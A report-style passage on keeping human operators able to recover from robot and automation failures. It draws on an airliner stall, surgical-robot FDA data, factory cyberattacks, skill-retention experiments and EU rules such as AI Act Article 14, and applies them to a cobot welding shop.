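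The aircraft was still flying normally at that point. The usual response to unreliable airspeed in cruise is to hold a known pitch and engine power until the readings return, which they did within about a minute. Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. To recover, the crew had to lower the nose and keep it down, but the copilot mostly kept pulling back. The captain returned after about a minute and a half and did not resolve the confusion. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

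The crew had some parts of corrective capacity but lacked others. They had full access to the controls and full authority to use them, and they noticed the failure at once because the autopilot's disconnection set off an alarm. However, they did not work out the state of the aircraft. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute, but neither copilot acted as if the aircraft had stalled.

The design of the warning made this harder. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the data as invalid and silenced the warning. When the copilot lowered the nose, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again, so the right action seemed to bring the problem back. An operator would face a similar problem if a cobot's alarm went quiet whenever its camera could no longer detect the seam.

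The copilots also lacked manual skill. The investigators attributed the accident partly to "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as quoted by AINonline. The copilots had never trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude. For this task, never-skilling therefore describes their situation better than deskilling, although people often cite the crash as proof that automation had eroded pilots' flying skills. There is also no earlier measure of their skill for comparison, as with the cruise ship that Strauch analysed.

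Time was short, but holding the aircraft steady for the first minute would probably have been enough. Surprise may explain why a trained pilot didn't do that, and the simulator experiment with unexpected stalls makes this explanation more plausible.

The crash is strong evidence that a crew with working controls, full authority and thousands of flying hours can still fail to recover, but it does not show how often that happens. Before 2009, other crews flying the same family of aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. Those flights drew little public attention because they had no serious consequences.

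### Restarting the robot or operating without it

Records of surgical robots cover far more failures, including many that the team coped with. The surgeon sits at a console and controls the instruments, which the robot moves inside the patient. If the robot fails, the team may restart it, continue by another method, or stop and operate another day.

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, collected 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received about surgical robots between 2000 and 2013. They wrote software to extract details from the reports' free text and checked its output by hand. About three-quarters of the reports concerned malfunctions, such as burnt or broken pieces of an instrument falling into the patient, electrical sparks, or instruments moving when they shouldn't. There were also 1,391 reports of injuries and 144 of deaths.

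In 1,104 cases, the problem interrupted the operation.

| What the team did | Share of all reports | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted the system | 3.1% | 330 |
| Converted to a non-robotic technique | 7.3% | 780 |
| Rescheduled the operation | 2.5% | 270 |

These numbers add up to more than 1,104 because some teams took more than one of these steps, such as restarting the robot and then converting when that failed.

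In a conversion, the surgeon stops using the robot and continues either with hand-held instruments through small incisions or by opening the patient up. This is the closest thing in any of these records to a welder setting the cobot aside and picking up a torch. About 780 teams evidently had the instruments and someone who could attempt this. But Alemzadeh and colleagues did not report how well the converted operations went compared with ordinary ones, or how recently the surgeons had worked without a robot.

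The choice between the options may depend on more than skill. Teams rescheduled surgery in 9.5% of the urology reports but only 0.8% of the gynaecology reports. Urologists are unlikely to be that much less able to operate without a robot. They may have found more of the faults before the first incision, when postponing is easy, or the two specialties may report different kinds of event. Similarly, a shop that stops production when its cobot fails may lack welders, or it may have enough finished brackets in stock.

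A falling rate of conversion to open surgery is just as hard to interpret. An earlier analysis of FDA reports, summarised by Alemzadeh and colleagues, found fewer malfunctions and fewer conversions with newer robots and more robotic experience. Experienced teams may have become better at fixing the robot, but they may also have become more reluctant to work without it, as one would expect if their other skills had faded.

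### How much the surgical reports miss

The FDA received about 98% of the reports from manufacturers and distributors, and Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. Results from individual hospitals that published their total number of operations as well as their failures give some idea of how much is missing. On average, the robot malfunctioned in 3% of these operations, and a failure forced the team to convert in 0.9%.

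American surgeons performed about 1,745,000 robotic operations during the FDA study period. At the hospitals' average rate, failures would have led to conversion in about 15,700 of them, but the FDA reports contain about 780 such conversions. If the hospitals were typical, the national database recorded only about one in 20.

The hospitals studied may not have been typical. Their rates of failure-related conversion ranged from 0.1% to 2.7%, and some of the studies may have covered older, less reliable robots. Even at the lowest rate, there would have been about 1,700 conversions, more than twice the number in the database.

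The hospital figures, unlike the FDA reports, also allow a rough estimate of how often a malfunction leads to conversion. If 3% of operations had a malfunction and 0.9% were converted because of one, about 30% of malfunctions led to conversion. In the other 70%, the team presumably fixed the fault, worked around it or postponed the operation. The estimate is crude because it divides one average by another and the hospitals defined malfunctions differently, but it is based on a count of operations that includes those in which nothing went wrong.

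Trends in reports can be misleading on their own. Between 2004 and 2011, the FDA received about 550 reports per 100,000 operations a year on average. In 2013, it received about 1,000. Reports of injury and death stayed fairly steady from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000. This pattern could mean that robots failed more often while surgical teams became better at preventing harm. It could also mean only that manufacturers began to report more of the harmless malfunctions.

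The data are now old, though a later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still describes them as the most comprehensive on the subject. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) examined more recent reports on hip replacements. It found 546 events between 2017 and 2021, including 304 hardware failures during the operation. This study also relies on the FDA database, so it can't give a success rate either.

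Surgical teams probably recover more easily than most cobot operators would. The surgeon controls the robot's movements throughout, so in Bainbridge's terms is still operating and not just monitoring, and knows exactly what the instruments were doing when the robot stopped. Several trained colleagues are also in the room. A bracket operator who returns from another job to find the arm stopped has none of these advantages, although no patient is waiting.

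### Factories that lost their computers

A cobot failure usually affects one cell, but a cyberattack can leave a whole company without the computers it depends on, and so show how much of its production can continue.

In March 2019, ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files, spread through the network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. The company's smelters kept running with more manual work than usual. But some plants stopped in the division that presses aluminium into profiles for windows, cars and other products, and in the first days the division produced about half its normal output.

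A week after the attack, Hydro reported that most of this division was back at 70 to 80% of capacity, while the part that makes building systems was still almost at a standstill. It estimated the cost of the first full week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales and margins in the same division.

Employees worked from paper, and at some sites retired workers returned to help run the lines the old way. Bainbridge warned about this reliance on former manual operators. Their return suggests that some of the necessary knowledge had left with them, or at least that too few current employees still had it, and in ten years there may be no such retirees to bring back.

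However, the presses still shaped the aluminium during Hydro's "manual" operation. People mainly had to replace the information on which profile to make, for which customer and with which settings. Hydro's recovery is therefore better evidence about knowledge of the process than about hand skill. Even then, the output figures don't isolate the effect of that knowledge, because a plant could also lose production when order data were missing or when managers kept machines off to stop the software from spreading.

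The equivalent in the bracket shop would be losing the cobot's stored programs and the order list on the same morning. The shop could continue if it still had someone who could weld, and the drawings and weld settings were printed or remembered. If any of these were missing, the others would be of little use.

In a more recent outage, the factories couldn't fall back in this way. After a cyberattack at the end of August 2025, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems, and production at its British plants stopped for about five weeks. Its assembly workers still knew how to build cars. But a modern car plant makes many versions of a car on one line, and without computers to order and track the parts, it is hard to get the right door to the right car. Skilled workers in such a plant can't make up for the loss of those computers.

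Neither outage tested a cobot, so they are useful mainly as a warning about how people interpret output. Hydro's division ran at half capacity while Jaguar Land Rover produced nothing, but this doesn't show that Hydro's workers were more skilled, because the two companies relied on their computers for different things.

### Which recoveries leave a record

Accident files record recoveries that failed. Organisations such as airlines, hospitals and chemical plants also collect reports of near misses, in which something went wrong but somebody or something prevented harm. A good near-miss report describes how people detected, explained and corrected the failure, so it can reveal skills that an accident report leaves out. But near-miss reports cover only cases that ended well and that someone thought worth reporting.

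Most small recoveries end up in neither file. A welder who knocks the torch, straightens it at once and spoils no brackets has little reason to fill in a form, and might prefer that nobody knew. The German car-body worker's interventions also prevented trouble that would otherwise have been recorded.

Combining the two files doesn't solve the problem. Let $r$ be the true share of failures from which workers recover, $a$ the chance that a successful recovery gets reported, and $b$ the chance that a failed one does. The share of successes in the combined files is then

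$$\hat r=\frac{ra}{ra+(1-r)b}.$$

This equals the true rate only if $a$ and $b$ are the same, or if recoveries always succeed or always fail. Usually $b$ is much larger, because a failed recovery leaves scrap, damage or an injured person. An invented example shows how misleading the result can be.

| Invented figures | Factory A | Factory B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful recoveries | 950 | 700 |
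| Successful recoveries reported | 19 (2%) | 140 (20%) |
| Failed recoveries reported | 40 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Successes among all reports | 32% | 37% |
| True recovery rate | 95% | 70% |

Workers at factory A recover from faults far more often, but its records make it look slightly worse because few workers there report the faults they fix. If a campaign to encourage reporting led them to report 20% of their successes, the share of recorded faults that workers fixed would rise from 32% to 83% without anyone becoming more skilled.

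The robot injury data are an extreme case of the same problem, because regulators hear about nearly every death and almost none of the jams that workers clear safely. Twelve deaths during unjamming, sensor cleaning and troubleshooting could have come from thousands of such jobs or from many millions. The deaths are a good reason to examine how people make a robot safe before they reach into it, but they don't show that workers are bad at intervening.

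A factory could get a usable rate by starting from the failures instead of the reports. For a month, it could list every stop in the robot controller's log and every defective part found at inspection, then find out who noticed each one, what they thought was wrong, what they did and whether the fault came back. The hospitals that counted failures in all their robotic operations did something similar. The log would still not show a cobot that drifts without stopping, so the factory would also have to measure a random sample of the parts that passed inspection.

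## Trials and rules meant to keep workers able to intervene

A factory can try to keep its workers ready for failures by giving them refresher training, temporarily handing some of the machine's work back to them, or warning them when they rely on it too much. Researchers have tested versions of all three, though not with cobots. Laws and safety standards require competence and training but are much vaguer about how workers should keep up their skills.

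### Practising a rare procedure

People tend to forget procedures like restarting a robot cell, because the steps have a fixed order and a reliable robot seldom requires them. Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum, have studied a similar task for years. Their participants learn to start up a simulated waste-water plant by setting valves and switching on heaters in the right order. They have three or four minutes to complete the 11 to 13 basic steps, and the simulation measures how much purified gas they produce.

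Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting skill decay*, compared four kinds of refresher in two experiments with 68 people each. According to Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*, participants had the refresher a week after training and took the test a week after that. The control groups went the full two weeks without practice.

People who repeated the start-up, or performed it to demonstrate their skill, could still do it at the final test. Those who rehearsed the steps on paper or took a knowledge test still knew the procedure two weeks after training, but they had become moderately worse at carrying it out. Operators may therefore score well on a factory's annual written test on restarting the cobot but struggle to do it at the teach pendant.

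In a larger comparison, *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018), 240 engineering students were trained and the results of 226 were analysed. Some learned a start-up procedure with a fixed order. Others learned one whose last steps depended on a temperature reading, or had to run a second sequence at the same time. The table shows how many of the possible mistakes they made on their first attempt at the final test.

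| Refresher a week earlier | Fixed order | Steps depend on a reading | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four start-ups with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One start-up without help | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Across all three tasks, people who had practised with the manual made significantly fewer mistakes than those who had been tested with one start-up without help. The tested group did no better than people who had done written exercises. The practice group had an advantage over the tested group because it started the plant four times rather than once. The results are therefore good evidence that repetition helps, but not that a manual is better than a test.

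Frank and Kluge's results give little support to their suggestion that a skill test might be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. They say each refresher took about 30 minutes. In the start-up procedure for which they thought the test most efficient, people who took it made far more mistakes than people who practised.

Practice slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. With the fixed order, gas production by students who had practised fell from 329 litres at the end of training to 207 at the final test, while production by those with no refresher fell from 337 to 83. Both declines look larger than they were, because the researchers compared each person's best attempt in training with their first attempt at the final test.

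### When the first attempt matters

A refresher is less useful if workers can quickly relearn the task on the job. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, had 76 students attempt the final test five times. On the first attempt, the groups that had practised a week earlier averaged 257 and 276 litres, while the groups without that practice averaged 127 and 150. By the third attempt, the groups no longer differed significantly.

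In the bracket shop, a welder who has lost some precision can practice a few seams on scrap steel, so a refresher would save the shop perhaps half an hour. But workers can't safely practice by reaching into a cell that still has power. If a factory can offer only a little refresher training, it should cover making the cell safe and any fault that a worker must correct within seconds.

The same experiment tested whether stress affects recall. Just before the final test, half the students gave a mock job interview and counted backwards in steps of 17 in front of two unresponsive judges in white coats. The stressed students did not produce significantly less gas, but they more often forgot a side task, which was to report the level of one tank every 50 seconds. Among students who had practised, those under stress made an average of 2.4 of the three reports, while those without stress made all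 three.

Practice also improved performance on the side task but did not make people significantly less vulnerable to stress. An operator whose supervisor is waiting for production to resume might likewise restart the cobot correctly but forget to check the first few seams.

Students who had practised did no better than the others on a written test of the procedure. But Kluge and colleagues gave the test after the five start-ups, which may have refreshed everyone's memory, so the result doesn't rule out that practice helps people remember the procedure.

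### Routine work is not a refresher

Kluge's slides also describe an experiment on whether routine work maintains a rarely used skill. During a three-week break from the start-up procedure, some participants came back for 20-minute sessions in which they ran the simulated plant normally but never had to start it. Kluge concludes that normal operation alone does not keep people ready for unusual situations.

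This fits what the Dutch interviews suggested about operators who write a program once and then only press start. But it is a weak test of Böhle's theory because students watching a screen can't feel a rough edge or hear a worn bearing.

Instead of refreshing workers' memory, software can reduce how much they need to remember. Kluge describes software that directs the user's gaze to the next control in the procedure, and thinks it might partly make up for a long break. Like the repair tablet that KUKA's apprentices used, it helps only in situations that someone foresaw.

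All the start-up experiments tested novices after a few weeks, so they provide little evidence about experienced workers. They also tested only one or two intervals, so a factory can't use them to decide whether operators need a refresher every month or every year.

Field trials in the chemical industry come closer to real work. *What should I do now?* reports that 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios after refreshing their emergency skills in virtual reality. In a second trial, 45 people practised teamwork skills in three game-like sessions at work and then used those skills more. These trials suggest that short refreshers are practical in industry. However, the technical trial again involved trainees, and their improvement in virtual emergencies may not carry over to real ones.

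### Handing the task back for ten minutes

Refreshers maintain a skill, but an operator also has to notice that something is wrong. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a short period of manual work would help people monitor a machine afterwards.

In three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while watching for failures in an automated system that handled the engines. The researchers handed the engine task back to everyone in one group for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session, then automated it again. In another group, the handover depended on how well participants had been performing.

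Both methods improved monitoring of the automation. Parasuraman and colleagues were testing a remedy for inattention, not for lost skill. Doing the task may have reminded people what normal readings look like, or it may only have interrupted a dull job. If the interruption caused the improvement, any change of activity might work as well.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The participants went back to monitoring straight away and the experiment ended soon after, whereas a seam may drift over two weeks. The method also would not help an operator who leaves the cell while the cobot runs.

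### Scheduled manual work in a robot cell

A shop could apply this by having the operator weld some brackets by hand every shift in the cobot's own fixture. The operator would have to look closely at the clamps and the joint, and might notice that a piece no longer sits where it used to. Welding at a separate bench would exercise the same hand skill, but the operator would learn nothing about the state of the cell.

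The cost depends on how much slower the person is. If a share $m$ of production time goes to manual work, and a person works at a fraction $v$ of the cobot's speed, the share of output lost is

$$L=m(1-v).$$

Parasuraman's participants did the engine task themselves for 10 of 90 minutes, or one-ninth of the time. At one of the Dutch firms, the welding cobot worked three times as fast as people had, so $v$ is one-third. With these figures, the bracket shop would lose about 7% of its output, or 18 of the 240 brackets it makes in a shift. One hour of manual welding in a 40-hour week would reduce output by only 1.7%, or 20 brackets a week.

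These figures exclude the time needed to make the cell safe, change over and restart. If a shop had a spare welding set, the operator could practise at the bench while the cobot runs, and the shop would lose no cobot output. However, the operator would lose an hour of other work, and nobody would be watching the cobot during that hour.

One schedule is unlikely to maintain both awareness of the cell and hand skill well. Short, frequent sessions in the cell should help awareness more, because the condition of the clamps and the steel changes from week to week. To maintain hand skill, a welder probably needs longer sessions and harder joints, but less often. On either schedule, somebody should inspect the hand-made seams and tell the welder what was wrong with them. Otherwise the welder practises without the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential to learning.

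Scheduled manual work also takes time away from filling orders. In the economic model of backup skill, a firm may rationally spend less on that skill as failures become rarer. A busy supervisor could easily cancel the practice hour every week without any visible harm.

### Toyota's manual lines

Bloomberg's *'Gods' Make Comeback at Toyota as Humans Steal Jobs From Robots* (2014) reported that Toyota had set up about 100 work areas in its Japanese factories where people did by hand what machines would normally do. At a plant in Toyota City, workers hammered and turned metal into crankshafts. Mitsuru Kawai, the veteran in charge, argued that people who only tend machines can't improve them, because they must first understand the work well enough to teach it to the machine.

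This resembles Böhle's view that workers need direct contact with the material. It addresses both deskilling and never-skilling, because it gives recruits who have only known automated production somewhere to learn the craft.

Toyota reported that it had cut material waste in crankshaft production at the plant by about 10% and shortened the production line by 96% in three years. But these figures measure how well Toyota redesigned its process, not whether workers from the manual areas found faults sooner than others or could keep production going when a machine failed. Toyota is also known for constantly improving its factories, and might have made some of these savings anyway.

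The manual lines are therefore evidence that a large manufacturer thought craft knowledge was worth paying for. A direct test of their effect would be simple compared with setting up 100 work areas. Toyota could give the same unexpected machine fault to workers who had spent time on a manual line and to similar workers who had not.

### Feedback on relying on an assistant

Some operators may choose not to practise even when they can. An experiment with AI assistants tested whether people do more of the work themselves when they can see how much they have been handing over to the assistant.

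In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 adults in the UK practise arithmetic with fractions. Most could use a chatbot that explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only on request. Everyone then took a test of six new problems without the chatbot.

After each practice problem, some participants received a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding next time. The message did not tell them to use the assistant less. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. Another group had both.

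| Condition | Problems where people requested the full answer | Correct answers in the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | not applicable | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct test answer (odds ratio 1.51). The points scheme had no detectable effect on either. It made people consult the assistant less, but they seem to have cut back on useful hints as well as full answers.

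The evidence for the feedback is promising but not strong. Maier and colleagues used one-tailed tests, as they had announced in advance, and two-tailed tests would give p-values of roughly 0.05 and 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for test performance runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, the value for no effect.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment didn't measure the loss of an established skill, because participants practised and took the test in one sitting. Those with the assistant alone did not do significantly worse than those without it, and the group with feedback scored about the same as people who had never had an assistant. At best, the feedback messages prevented a harm too small to detect in this experiment.

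Solving typed arithmetic problems has little in common with guiding a welding torch. A welder can learn from a message that they are out of practice, but they still need hours of welding to regain a steady hand. Participants also chose how much help to request on every problem, whereas a cobot operator usually can't choose whether the robot welds the next bracket.

Diagnosis is a closer match, since an operator with a tablet can either ask for the repair straight away or first try to work out the cause. The cobot's software could display a message saying that the operator had cleared the last six stops without finding the causes. That might encourage the operator to investigate the seventh, if they have the time and permission. A factory would have to test this with real faults, because a message that delays an urgent repair could do more harm than good.

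### Matching the remedy to the gap

These remedies serve different parts of corrective capacity, so a factory has to know what its workers lack before choosing one.

| Remedy | What it could maintain | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Practising the restart and other rare procedures | Robot knowledge | Fewer mistakes by students a week after the refresher |
| Written rehearsal | Knowledge of the steps | Preserved knowledge better than performance |
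| Short spells of manual work in the cell | Awareness | Better monitoring in a flight simulation |
| Regular bench work or a manual line | Manual skill | Recent practice helps pilots, but nobody has tested recovery from a cobot failure |
| Feedback on reliance | The habit of diagnosing faults oneself | Fewer requests for full answers in an arithmetic task |
| Permission, access and protected time | Authority and time | Not tested in any of these trials |

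The item in the last row may be the cheapest to provide, because a shop can give a trained welder the password and an hour to investigate without buying anything. However, the keyboard experiment showed that people who can edit a program also need a robust system and some help.

### What the European rules and ISO 10218 require

Besides any remedies it chooses for itself, a factory has legal duties. In Europe, the rules that apply most directly to robots are the EU AI Act, the EU Machinery Regulation and ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots.

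| | Robots covered | Who has the main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Only those with high-risk AI | AI provider and the factory using it | 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Machinery Regulation | New robots and cells sold in the EU, with or without AI | Manufacturer | 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their applications | Manufacturer and integrator | Published in 2025, voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding |

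Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together the two articles touch on almost every part of corrective capacity except manual skill.

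However, most of today's cobots probably fall outside these rules. An arm that only repeats a stored path does not use AI as the Act defines it. AI in a machine generally counts as high-risk only if it performs a safety function and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A self-learning camera system that slows the arm when someone approaches could qualify. The bracket shop's camera, which finds the joint to be welded, would not qualify if an error could only spoil a weld.

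According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments in 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Lawmakers also negotiated over whether to regulate AI in machinery through the Machinery Regulation instead, so robot makers need to check the amended text before assuming that Articles 14 and 26 apply to them directly.

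The Machinery Regulation covers far more cobots, though not those already in use unless someone substantially modifies them. Manufacturers must supply instructions for safe use, including what to do after a breakdown or blockage and, where necessary, how to train operators. Where relevant, they must also design machines that work with some autonomy to communicate their planned actions in a way operators can understand. This could improve operators' awareness, much as the projected instructions did in the ball-steering experiment. But supplying training instructions doesn't ensure that anyone at the factory reads them, and the employer's duty to train workers comes mainly from separate workplace safety law.

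ISO 10218 deals mostly with preventing injury. It covers safety functions, operating modes, safe access to the cell and the information users need. Workers can follow its sequence for entering and restarting a cell to recover the system without getting hurt, but the sequence doesn't cover how to tell a bent torch from a shifted fixture.

None of the three requires a factory to prove that a worker can recover from a robot failure. As Gan and Gan point out, the AI Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they have. A factory could send an operator on a course in 2028 and never check whether they could still find a fault in 2033.

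### Professions that require recent practice

Gan and Gan describe stricter rules for US nuclear reactor operators, who keep their active status only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also practise certain abnormal events every year, on a simulator if necessary. They must also pass an annual operating test, which comes closer than anything else in these rules to proving that someone can intervene.

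US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. This ensures that they have some recent practice, but not that they have flown much by hand between take-off and landing. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying, and little ability to find out how often they did it.

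Manufacturing has its own precedent in ISO 9606-1, the international standard for testing welders who work with steel. A welder's certificate stays valid only if a responsible person confirms every six months that the welder has been doing the kind of work it covers. This gives a shop whose customers require certified welders a reason to keep its backup welder in practice. But the certificate covers only welding by hand, so a welder could stay certified without ever having corrected a cobot's path.

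A factory could extend this approach to the cobot. Twice a year, a supervisor could shift the fixture by a few millimetres or load a slightly wrong tool centre point, while leaving the arm's safety functions intact. The operator would have to find the fault, make the cell safe, correct the program and produce a sound bracket. At two minutes a bracket, an hour-long test would reduce output by 30 brackets.
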